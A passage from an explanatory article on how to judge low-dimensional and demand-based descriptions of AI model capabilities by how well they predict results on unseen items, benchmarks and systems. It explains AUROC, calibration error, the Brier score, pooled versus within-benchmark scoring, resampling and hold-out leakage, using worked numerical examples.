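# Testing capability profiles of AI models by prediction: a few general factors against task demands

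## What are the two ways of describing a model's capabilities, and why judge them by prediction?

Developers and researchers find out what an AI model can do mostly by testing it. The model under test is the *system*. An *item* is a single question or problem, and a *task* is a set of similar items. For example, addition is a task and "3 + 5" is one of its items. A *benchmark* is a published test made of one or more tasks. Testing produces a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and success or failure in each cell.

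Such tables grow quickly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran 15 language models on 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing a table of 241,620 cells. People want a description of each system that is short enough to read and general enough to predict how the system will do on tasks it has not yet tried. There are two main ways to produce one. A *low-dimensional representation* describes a system by one or a few numbers that a statistical procedure extracts from the scores of many systems on many tests. A *demand-based representation* rates how much of various capabilities each item requires, and describes a system by the levels it can meet.

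### One table, described twice

An invented table with four systems and four items shows how both ways of describing capabilities work. The syllogism is a hard puzzle about how several overlapping categories relate. The contract item is a dense page of text with a question about its meaning. The sum is easy. In the false-belief story, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the system must say where Sally will look for it.

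| | Syllogism | Contract | Sum | False belief | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | failure | success | success | failure | 2 of 4 |
| System B | success | failure | success | failure | 2 of 4 |
| System C | success | success | success | success | 4 of 4 |
| System D | failure | failure | success | failure | 1 of 4 |

The last column is the usual summary. It ranks the systems, but "2 of 4" doesn't show which two items System A got wrong. Real scores have the same limitation. DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, we can't use that figure to estimate the model's chances on a particular problem, even if the problem is plainly easy or plainly hard.

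Knowing how hard each item is helps a good deal in predicting results. Every system solved the sum and only one solved the false-belief story, so a middling system will probably pass the sum and fail the story, as both A and B did. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, applies this principle by placing abilities and difficulties on a common scale. But a single scale cannot reproduce this table. System A solved the contract and failed the syllogism, while B did the reverse, so no single ordering of the items from easy to hard fits both rows.

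A low-dimensional representation deals with this by adding a second number, and a third if necessary. In its simplest, linear form, the estimated score of system *s* on test *j* is

$$\hat{y}_{sj} = b_j + w_{j1}z_{s1} + \dots + w_{jk}z_{sk}$$

where the *z*'s are the few numbers that describe the system, the *w*'s are weights for how strongly the test depends on each of them, and *b* is the test's average. In the invented table, one number might stand for overall strength and another for a leaning towards logic over reading. The procedure (principal component analysis is a common choice) finds all of these values from the scores alone. It does not know what a syllogism is, and the analyst has to decide afterwards what each extracted number means.

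In practice, each column is usually a whole benchmark, and each cell holds an average score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard of this kind with 12 benchmarks and 421 rows, where each row was one model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 rows had a score in every column.

A demand-based representation starts from the test items instead. A person, or more often another language model following written instructions, rates each item's *demand level* for each of several capabilities. Zhou and colleagues use 18 such scales, running from 0 (the item requires none of this capability) to 5+. A system's *ability* on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds about half the time. A system with an ability of 2 therefore has even odds at level 2, better odds at level 1 and worse odds at level 3, provided the items are no harder in other ways.

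Their preprint gives the example of a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). It doesn't name the four scales, but suppose they are modelling other minds, logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and quantitative reasoning, that the system is System A, and that the item is the syllogism. The syllogism requires no modelling of other minds or quantitative reasoning, and A's verbal comprehension is well above the level required. But it requires logical reasoning at level 4 and A's is at level 2, so we would predict that A fails because its logical reasoning is too weak. The comparison also suggests that a system with more logical ability, or an easier syllogism, would change the outcome.

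How confident the prediction should be depends on how one combines the four comparisons. One rule from Zhou and colleagues turns each gap between ability and demand into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which equals one half when ability and demand match. Here the gaps of +1, −2, +3 and +2 give probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which would predict success. Their geometric mean, which gives low values more influence, is 0.52. The estimate drops to 0.12 only if the weakest capability determines the outcome.

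So the verdict of failure assumes that strength in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Psychometricians call such abilities non-compensatory. The assumption is plausible for the syllogism, since reading the question well does not solve it. It is wrong for other tasks, such as recognising a person in a blurred video, where the viewer can go by the voice. Researchers can train an *assessor* instead of fixing a rule by hand. This is a separate predictor that learns from a system's past results how demands relate to success. It then estimates, before the system runs, whether the system will succeed on a given item.

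The two descriptions also need different information. Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's abilities from that system's results alone, and they object that extracted factors shift whenever new systems are added to the data. That is a fair objection in a field that replaces its systems every few months. But their method required people to choose the 18 scales and write the rating instructions. Factor extraction needs no such choices, and it can find a pattern that nobody thought to write a scale for.

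### The case for testing on unseen items

Demand profiles can explain results that look contradictory. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares the results of one mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning. The model scores 90.5% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH (olympiad mathematics), 59.1% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while hard OlymMATH items reach 4 and even 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems, yet the model does slightly worse on it. The ratings suggest that this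 is because GPQA questions also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

All four scores were already known when the authors gave this explanation. It is satisfying, but an explanation given after the results is weak evidence for the scales behind it.

Psychologists have long worried about this problem, and two of their terms help here. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for attributes they called constructs, such as anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly and for which no single outcome is the final standard. *Predictive validity* is a more modest property, which a test has if its scores correlate with some outcome that the tester observes later. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer gives job applicants a test with wooden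 blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something useful about the job, not whether workers can handle blocks.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies both terms to language models, where construct validity matters most for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as "reasoning". Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

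One reason to use prediction to choose between the two representations is that either one can easily be made to fit a table that is already full. An analyst can always improve the fit of a low-dimensional representation by extracting another number, but with as many numbers as columns, the fit is perfect and the description is no shorter than the table. Where to stop is partly convention. Zhu mentions one earlier analysis that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60, and notes that such counts depend on the stopping rule as well as the data. Demand ratings also allow explanations after the fact. If System A does solve the syllogism, a defender of the ratings can decide that the puzzle deserved a 2 instead of a 4, or that A's good reading made up for its weak logic.

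The next premise is that a description which captures something general about a system should also hold for cases that weren't used to produce it. If A's level of 2 in logic is a fact about A, and not about the particular puzzles used to estimate it, then A should also struggle with hard logic puzzles from a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was the reason for having constructs. A counsellor has to predict how a client will behave in new and sometimes unique situations, for which no one has computed a correlation with the test, so the counsellor has to rely on something more general than the test score.

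Unseen cases should therefore decide between the two descriptions. Cronbach and Meehl similarly held that a researcher who revises a theory after a failed prediction must gather fresh data to rule out that the revision merely fits the quirks of the first sample. They also held that successful predictions count for more when the outcomes are very different from one another. By that standard, predicting success on a new benchmark is better evidence than predicting success on a few more items from an old one.

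The number of factors worth keeping can depend on the test. When Zhu applied a standard rule for counting factors to the 96 complete rows of the leaderboard, the result was one factor. Zhu also hid one of the economic benchmarks (tests meant to resemble paid professional work) at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Three factors then did better than one with linear prediction methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

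There are two reasons to be cautious about judging descriptions by prediction. First, a failed prediction does not show which part of the reasoning was wrong. If A solves the syllogism despite a prediction that it would fail, the mistake may be in the puzzle's rating, the estimate of A's logic, or the rule that combined the gaps. Second, unseen cases can only decide between two descriptions if both are tested on the same cases. Zhu predicts a system's average score on a benchmark from its averages on eleven others, whereas Zhou and colleagues predict success or failure on single items. A good result on one of these problems does not show that the method would outperform the other method on the other problem.

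### Does good prediction show that the dimensions are real?

The main objection to the whole approach is that a description can predict well without identifying a real capability. If the syllogism is hard for every model, any description that separates hard items from easy ones will predict A's failure, whether or not A has anything that could be called "logical reasoning". Low-dimensional descriptions have a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language-model scores is often a proxy for model size. Bigger models tend to do better on most tasks, so a factor that tracks size will predict well without identifying any particular capability.

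Philosophers of measurement disagree about how much this matters. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three positions. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to things one can observe, and they wrote that it is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" Freiesleben prefers this last view for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and because talk of capabilities can help describe and predict behaviour without settling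 that question.

How serious the objection is depends on how the description will be used. The employer with the blocks can ignore it. It matters to someone who plans to improve System A by training its logic, because that plan assumes that the shortfall in logic causes the failure, and a correct forecast doesn't prove that. Zhou and colleagues speak of causal explanation, which prediction on unseen items can't establish by itself. Such prediction can show whether the dimensions add anything to simpler predictors, such as the size of the model or the plain difficulty of the item. If they add nothing, there is little reason to believe in them.

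### Deciding about a task nobody has tested

Most people who use these systems have a practical question close to the employer's. Kearns observes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do the mathematics in a tax return or an insurance quote, not what it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark.

Suppose an insurer is considering System A for checking claims, a task on which A has never been tested. A's overall score of 2 out of 4 is not much help. With a demand-based representation, the insurer can have a sample of claims rated for their demands and compare the ratings with A's abilities. If many claims require logic at level 4, it can send those to System B, which solved the syllogism. Zhou and colleagues list this kind of routing as one use of their method, and turning down requests on which a system will probably fail as another. With a low-dimensional representation,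 the insurer would first need some other systems' scores on the claims, because without them there are no weights for the new task. Once it has scores for B, C and D, the insurer can estimate how A would do without running A.

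## How is a prediction of success or failure scored?

Suppose a predictor gives System A a 70% chance of checking one of the insurer's claims correctly, and A gets the claim wrong. The prediction may still have been a good one, because a 70% chance of success means a 30% chance of failure. Judging the predictor takes a large batch of predictions, which can be scored for discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* means that the items a system solves had higher predicted probabilities than the items it fails. *Calibration* means that the probabilities match the observed success rates, so that the system solves about 70% of the items to which the predictor gave 0.7. Zhou and colleagues measure discrimination with AUROC and calibration with expected calibration error (ECE).

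A predictor can do well on both measures with almost no information about the items. In an invented example, system A solves 90 of 100 items on a reading benchmark and 30 of 100 on a logic benchmark. The predictor uses only these two averages, so it gives every reading item a 0.9 probability of success and every logic item 0.3. It does not distinguish hard logic items from easy ones.

### Ranking successes above failures

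AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", after a graph that plots hits against false alarms. There is an equivalent definition that needs no graph. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher predicted probability. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

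so that ties count half. A perfect ranking scores 1. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and so does giving every item the same probability.

In the example A has 120 successes and 80 failures, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 of them the success is a reading item and the failure is a logic item, so the predictor has the order right. In 30 × 10 = 300 pairs it is the other way round and the predictor has the order wrong. The remaining 3,000 pairs lie within one benchmark and are all ties. The AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.8125. (Swapping the two averages would give 0.1875, which can happen in tests on unseen benchmarks.)

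AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the predictor gave 0.52 to every reading item and 0.51 to every logic item, its AUROC would still be 0.8125, but an insurer who believed those probabilities would be badly wrong about how often the model succeeds at either kind of work.

### Checking the size of the probabilities

ECE picks up that kind of mistake. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and compares the average prediction in each bin with the success rate there:

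$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k \rvert$$

Here *N* is the number of items, *n* is the number in bin *k*, *p̄* is the average predicted probability in the bin, and *ȳ* is the share of its items that the system solved. In the example, the success rates in the 0.9 and 0.3 bins match the predictions, so the ECE is 0.

But ECE is also 0 for a predictor that gives 0.6, A's overall average, to all 200 items. That predictor is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between items, so ECE must be paired with a measure of discrimination.

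Binning can also make the reported calibration error too small. The predictor that gives 0.52 for reading and 0.51 for logic is off by 0.38 and 0.21, an average of 0.295. But both predictions fall in the same bin, where the average prediction is 0.515 and the success rate is 0.6, so the reported ECE is only 0.085. The overestimate for logic partly cancels the underestimate for reading. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that, even with unlimited data, the binned figure is never larger than the true calibration error and can be smaller.

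Limited data also biases ECE in the opposite direction. A bin of ten items with a true success rate of 0.5 will often contain four or six successes, and ECE counts the difference from five as error. It is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated predictor (*V-ECE*, 2026). If such a predictor's probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected ECE with ten bins is about 0.1 on 100 items and about 0.008 on 16,000.

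*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures the net bias on simulated datasets whose true calibration curve is known, and finds that the bias varies with the binning scheme, the number of bins and the sample size. For a squared version of ECE, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the bias also shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. So an ECE from a small benchmark is not comparable with one from a large pool of items, and small differences in ECE between a weak system and a strong one may come from this bias.

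### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number, and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the prediction for a reading item scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if A solves it and 0.9² = 0.81 if A fails, so the average over the reading benchmark is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The same calculation for logic gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The Brier score over all 200 items is 0.15.

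To see what goes into that figure, one can split it into three parts, a result that Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The derivation takes only a few lines, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. Put all items with the same predicted probability *p* into a group *g*, and let *q* be the share of them that the system solves. Each solved item then costs (1 − *p*)² and each failed item costs *p*². The group's average cost is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which multiplies out to *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*. Adding and subtracting *q*² turns that into

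$$(p_g-q_g)^2 + q_g(1-q_g)$$

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the group's squared calibration error. The term *q*(1 − *q*) remains even if the predicted probability is exactly right, because the group contains both successes and failures.

Next, average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the items, *n*/*N*. The overall success rate *ȳ* is the weighted average of the *q*'s. The average of their squares is *ȳ*² plus the variance of the *q*'s. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is therefore *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) minus that variance, and the whole score is

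$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

where

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(p_g-q_g)^2, \qquad \text{resolution} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(q_g-\bar{y})^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Despite its name, reliability is an error term, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the predictor sorts items into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the system and the items, and equals the Brier score of a predictor that always predicts the overall success rate. The Brier score splits exactly into these three terms when all the items in a group have the same predicted probability. If the groups are bins that mix different probabilities, the split has small extra terms.

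In the example, reliability is 0. Each benchmark's success rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.6, so resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is again 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

The first step of the derivation also shows that a predictor cannot improve its expected score by reporting probabilities higher or lower than it believes. If the true chance of success is *q*, the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*. Statisticians call such a measure strictly proper. AUROC and ECE are not strictly proper, because many wrong sets of probabilities also get the best possible value.

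The weakness of the raw Brier score is that it depends on how often the system succeeds overall (the base rate). Among the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, Babbage-002 solved 10.2% of the items and LLaMA-3.2-11B-Instruct solved 46.3%. Always predicting a system's average success rate would therefore score 0.09 for Babbage and 0.25 for LLaMA. A Brier score of 0.10 would be worse than that baseline for Babbage but much better than it for LLaMA.

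Weather forecasters correct for this with the *Brier skill score*, which Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, write as

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecast}}{\text{Brier score of the reference forecast}}$$

The reference is usually the long-run average, called "climatology". A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does as well as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the example, the skill against the overall mean is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375.

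*Log loss* is the main alternative to the Brier score. It averages −ln(*p*) over the items the system solves and −ln(1 − *p*) over those it fails. It is also strictly proper, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part split to every strictly proper score. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a predictor gives 0.99 to an item and the system fails, the Brier score for that item is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.9999 the Brier score rises only slightly, while the log loss doubles to 9.2. In the section's example, the log loss is 0.47, compared with 0.67 for always giving 0.6.

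### Pooled and within-benchmark scores

The predictor's overall AUROC of 0.81 comes entirely from A doing worse on the logic benchmark than on the reading benchmark. Within each benchmark, every item has the same predicted probability, so every pair of a success and a failure is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC, perfect calibration and skill of 0.375 therefore don't show that the predictor can tell which items within a benchmark A will get right.

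Hamill and Juras described this problem in weather forecasting with an imaginary planet that has two small islands. On each island the best possible forecast is the island's own climate, and the simulated forecasts were random draws from that climate, unrelated to the day's weather, so their skill should be zero. But when they pooled the islands and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero, both the Brier skill score and a skill score based on AUROC were positive, and rose as the islands' climates moved further apart. They recommend scoring each group separately, or at least comparing each forecast with its own group's average. In the two-benchmark example, using each benchmark's own average lowers the reference score from 0.24 to 0.15 and the skill from 0.375 to 0.

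Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two quantities:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both items come from the same group. In the example λ is 3,000/9,600 = 0.3125. The AUROC is 0.5 within benchmarks and 6,300/6,600 = 0.955 between them, which gives 0.8125 in total.

λ shrinks as the number of groups grows. The 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used vary widely in size. About a third of the items belong to MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions in 14 subject areas, while one language benchmark has only 29 items. If a system had about the same success rate on every benchmark, only about 15% of the pairs in a pooled AUROC would consist of two items from the same benchmark, and most of those pairs would come from MMLU-Pro.

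The choice between pooled and within-benchmark AUROC can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Suppose another predictor marks half the items in each benchmark as easy. Model A solves all 50 of the marked reading items and 40 of the other 50, and 27 of the 50 marked logic items and 3 of the other 50. That makes 77 of the 100 marked items and 43 of the 100 others, so the predictor gives every marked item a probability of 0.77 and every other item 0.43, regardless of benchmark.

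| Probabilities given | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within benchmarks | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Skill against overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 reading, 0.3 logic | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| 0.77 marked easy, 0.43 others | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.120 |
| 0.52 reading, 0.51 logic | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.244 | −0.018 |
| 0.6 for every item | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |

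Of the predictors in the table, only the one that marks easy items can distinguish between items in the same benchmark, but it does worse than the benchmark averages on pooled AUROC, Brier score and skill.

Real data show a similar effect. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tries to predict which tasks AI agents will solve. A predictor that gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.806, although it could not rank tasks within a benchmark. One that gave all tasks the same difficulty still reached 0.715. The predictions covered many agents, so a predictor could score well just by rating strong agents above weak ones. Pooling over systems therefore inflates AUROC, as pooling over benchmarks does.

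Pooled AUROC is useful when the insurer is deciding whether to give A the reading work or the logic work, because that choice depends on A's benchmark averages, and predictions that reflect those averages score higher. Once A is doing the logic work, only discrimination within the logic benchmark helps the insurer decide which cases a person should check.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that the difference matters in practice. They studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computing among AI agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success relative to the computing they required worked better than trying to detect and stop failing attempts. Stopping attempts early was worthwhile only when AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to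 0.93. The early-warning monitors they examined had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, although published pooled figures for such monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

A simple precaution is to calculate the AUROC that group averages alone would give. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula that needs only the size and base rate of each group. For five collections of recordings, in which between 11% and 52% of the speakers had depression, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.697 without using the recordings. They warn against subtracting this figure from a predictor's AUROC, because the predictor may make little use of the group differences. It is better to report the within-group AUROC as well.

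Analysts must also choose how to average the within-group figures. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight by pairs. In the example, this would give the logic benchmark 70% of the weight (2,100 of the 3,000 within-benchmark pairs), because its successes and failures are more evenly mixed and so form more pairs. Weighting by items would count the two benchmarks equally.

### Predicting a whole benchmark's score

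Most work on low-dimensional representations predicts a system's average score on a benchmark instead of individual successes and failures, so it uses different measures. The *mean absolute error* is the average gap between predicted and actual scores. The *root mean squared error* is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. If four predictions are off by 2, 2, 2 and 10 percentage points, the mean absolute error is 4 points and the root mean squared error is 5.3.

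*R squared* compares the squared misses with those of a predictor that always gives the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here each *y* is an actual score, *ŷ* is its prediction and *ȳ* is the mean of the actual scores. R squared depends heavily on the spread of the actual scores. With the four misses above, it is 0.94 if the actual scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and −4.6 if they are 62, 64, 66 and 68. A high R squared across systems that range from very weak to very strong may therefore be weak evidence that the predictor can tell two strong ones apart.

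None of these figures can be compared directly with an item-level AUROC. In the two-benchmark example, the predicted averages of 0.9 and 0.3 are exactly right, so both error measures are 0 and R squared is 1. The same two numbers, used as probabilities for single items, give a pooled AUROC of 0.81 and a within-benchmark AUROC of 0.5. R squared also differs between the two levels, because its formula applied to the 200 single outcomes is the same as the Brier skill score and gives 0.375.

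The gap arises because averaging hides differences between items. A representation fitted only to benchmark averages gives the same prediction for every item in a benchmark, so its within-benchmark AUROC would be 0.5 however good it was. To compare it fairly with a demand-based assessor, one can average the assessor's item probabilities into a predicted benchmark score and measure both predictions by the same error. This comparison rewards calibration but does not measure how well the assessor distinguishes between items.

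### How much could the score change with other benchmarks?

With the 16,108 items that Zhou and colleagues used, the usual formulas give a very small margin of error for an AUROC, probably too small. They assume that the items are independent, but items from one benchmark share a format, a subject and often an author, so a predictor that misjudges one will probably misjudge many others.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error of a model's average score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Survey statisticians calculate that grouping multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Twenty benchmarks of 800 items with a correlation of 0.05 would give a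 factor of about 41, so the 16,000 items would carry about as much information about an average as 390 independent ones.

The remedy is to resample whole benchmarks. The analyst draws 20 benchmarks at random from the 20, with replacement, keeps all the items of each, recalculates the AUROC and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A typical draw contains only about 13 different benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, which has a third of the items, is missing from 36% of the draws and appears at least twice in 26%, so the pooled AUROC can vary a good deal between draws. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses AUROC to measure how well a test detects books that a model saw in training. There, resampling paragraphs from the pooled books gave much narrower intervals than resampling books first and then paragraphs within them.

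The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling items within each benchmark is enough for a claim about further items from the same 20 benchmarks. A claim about new benchmarks requires resampling benchmarks, and a claim about new systems requires resampling systems, or whole model families if models from one developer behave alike.

Twenty benchmarks is a small sample. If the within-benchmark AUROC varied between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for its mean would be about ±0.05. That interval may be too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups (here, benchmarks) for the usual corrections, and puts the false-alarm rate with 11 to 20 groups at 8% to 12%, against a nominal 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard intervals perform poorly on small samples, and recommends a Bayesian model that represents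 the groups explicitly.

The difference between two predictors' scores is often more precise than either score alone. A benchmark that is hard to predict tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels if the analyst calculates the difference within each resample. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do this by using the same resamples for every predictor they compare. Two predictors with heavily overlapping intervals can still differ reliably if one does better on nearly every benchmark.

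## What counts as unseen, and how does information leak into the test?

AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score measure predictive power only if the predictor had no access to the outcomes in the test. How much a good score proves also depends on how far the test cases differ from the cases used to fit the predictor.

A *hold-out* is the data that analysts keep back for testing, which can be items, systems or both. In the table, the tests on items and the tests on systems each generally get harder from top to bottom.

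| Kept back | What can remain in the training data | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | Other items from the same tasks | Predictions for more items of the same kind |
| Whole tasks | Other tasks from the same benchmark | Predictions for a new subject in a familiar format |
| Whole benchmarks | Other benchmarks from the same source | Predictions for a new test, if it resembles the old ones no more than the held-out tests did |
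| Some systems | Other systems from the same family | Predictions for another size or version of a known model |
| Whole families | Other developers' systems from the same period | Predictions for a developer whose systems are new to the predictor |
| Systems released after a cut-off date | Earlier systems only | Predictions for future systems, over a similar stretch of time |
| New benchmarks and new systems together | Older systems' results on older benchmarks | Predictions for a new system in a new job |

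Most studies begin by holding out random items, using *cross-validation*. The analyst divides the items into, say, ten parts (folds), fits the predictor on nine, predicts the items in the tenth, and repeats this until every item has a prediction. Zhou and colleagues used ten folds for their in-distribution test, so a predictor tested on a biology question had usually been fitted on about 90% of the other biology questions.

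The battery has 63 tasks, 14 of which are subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Holding out physics leaves the other 13 subjects in the training data. Holding out whole benchmarks is stricter, but the 20 benchmarks come from only nine source papers, and 14 of them share a source with at least one other. Six come from TimeBench, a collection of tests about dates and the order of events. If only one of the six is held out, the predictor can still learn from the other five. Holding out everything from one source at a time would avoid this, but it would leave nine groups instead of 20.

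The same applies to systems. Holding out LLaMA-3.2-11B but fitting on the 3B and 90B versions tests whether the predictor can fill a gap in a known series. Holding out every LLaMA model tests whether the patterns carry over to another developer's work. A split by date is often harder still, because training methods can change across the industry at once. When developers began training models to reason at length before answering, a predictor fitted to earlier systems had no examples of the change, whereas a split by family would probably have left some reasoning models in the training data. A split by date also matches real forecasting, where data from the future isn't available.

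However, a new system is never entirely unseen. Zhou and colleagues fit a separate assessor for each system, which they can do only after running the system on the battery. A low-dimensional representation also requires the system's scores on a few benchmarks. A study should state which of the new system's results the predictor used.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, show how much the choice of held-out data can matter. They collected 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of language-model tests. Each record gives a model's family and size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score. When they split the records at random, their best predictor reached an R squared above 0.95. When they held out every result for certain pairs of model family and task, it fell to 0.86. The training data still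 included the same families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the same tasks. Only the combination was new, so Ye and colleagues describe their tests as interpolation. Low-dimensional representations are best suited to filling in missing combinations like these.

### Why a random split overstates predictive power

A random split can leak information into the test by leaving questions closely related to the test items in the training data. Zhou and colleagues' battery includes 253 reading questions from the LSAT, a US law-school admission test that asks several questions about each passage. With ten random folds, any other question about the same passage has about a 90% chance of being in the training data. If there are three such questions, the chance that at least one is in the training data is about 99.9%. The predictor can then do well by giving a test question roughly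 the success rate of the other questions about its passage, without capturing anything general about reading.

In the BIG-bench records, the near neighbours are different settings of one experiment. Ye and colleagues point out that a model's score with two worked examples in the prompt may be easy to predict when the training data include its scores with one and three.

The predictor can also learn which benchmark an item comes from. In the earlier example, System A solved 90% of the reading benchmark and 30% of the logic benchmark, and a predictor that used only these averages had a pooled AUROC of 0.81. This shortcut works on a random split because the test items come from the same two benchmarks and have about the same success rates. It is a good method if the predictor is only used on those benchmarks, but it fails on a new benchmark, whose average isn't known.

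You can often tell which benchmark a question comes from. A question that mentions molecules, for example, is probably from a chemistry test. Demand ratings can also reveal the source, because some benchmarks hardly overlap with the others in their demands. Besides the 18 demand scales, Zhou and colleagues give their assessor a feature called unguessability, the percentage chance that a random guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and 90 for one with ten, so it partly identifies the test's format.

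Low-dimensional studies often report the share of variance explained, which measures fit to existing scores rather than prediction of new ones. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that capture as much variation in the data as possible, including variation due to chance. In a table of random numbers the size of Zhu's complete one, which has 96 rows and 12 benchmark columns, each column holds about 8% of the variance, but the first component typically captures about 14%. That component would be useless for predicting a thirteenth column. Kearns makes a related criticism of principal components fitted to real scores, arguing that they explain variance greedily and so yield capability estimates that carry over poorly to new tasks.

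### How holding out benchmarks can reverse a ranking

Keeping back whole benchmarks removes the shortcut, but it can distort the score in the other direction. In the two-benchmark example, suppose the predictor knows nothing useful about a new benchmark and predicts A's average in the training data. It then gives every reading item 0.3, the logic average, when the analyst keeps back reading, and every logic item 0.9, the reading average, when the analyst keeps back logic.

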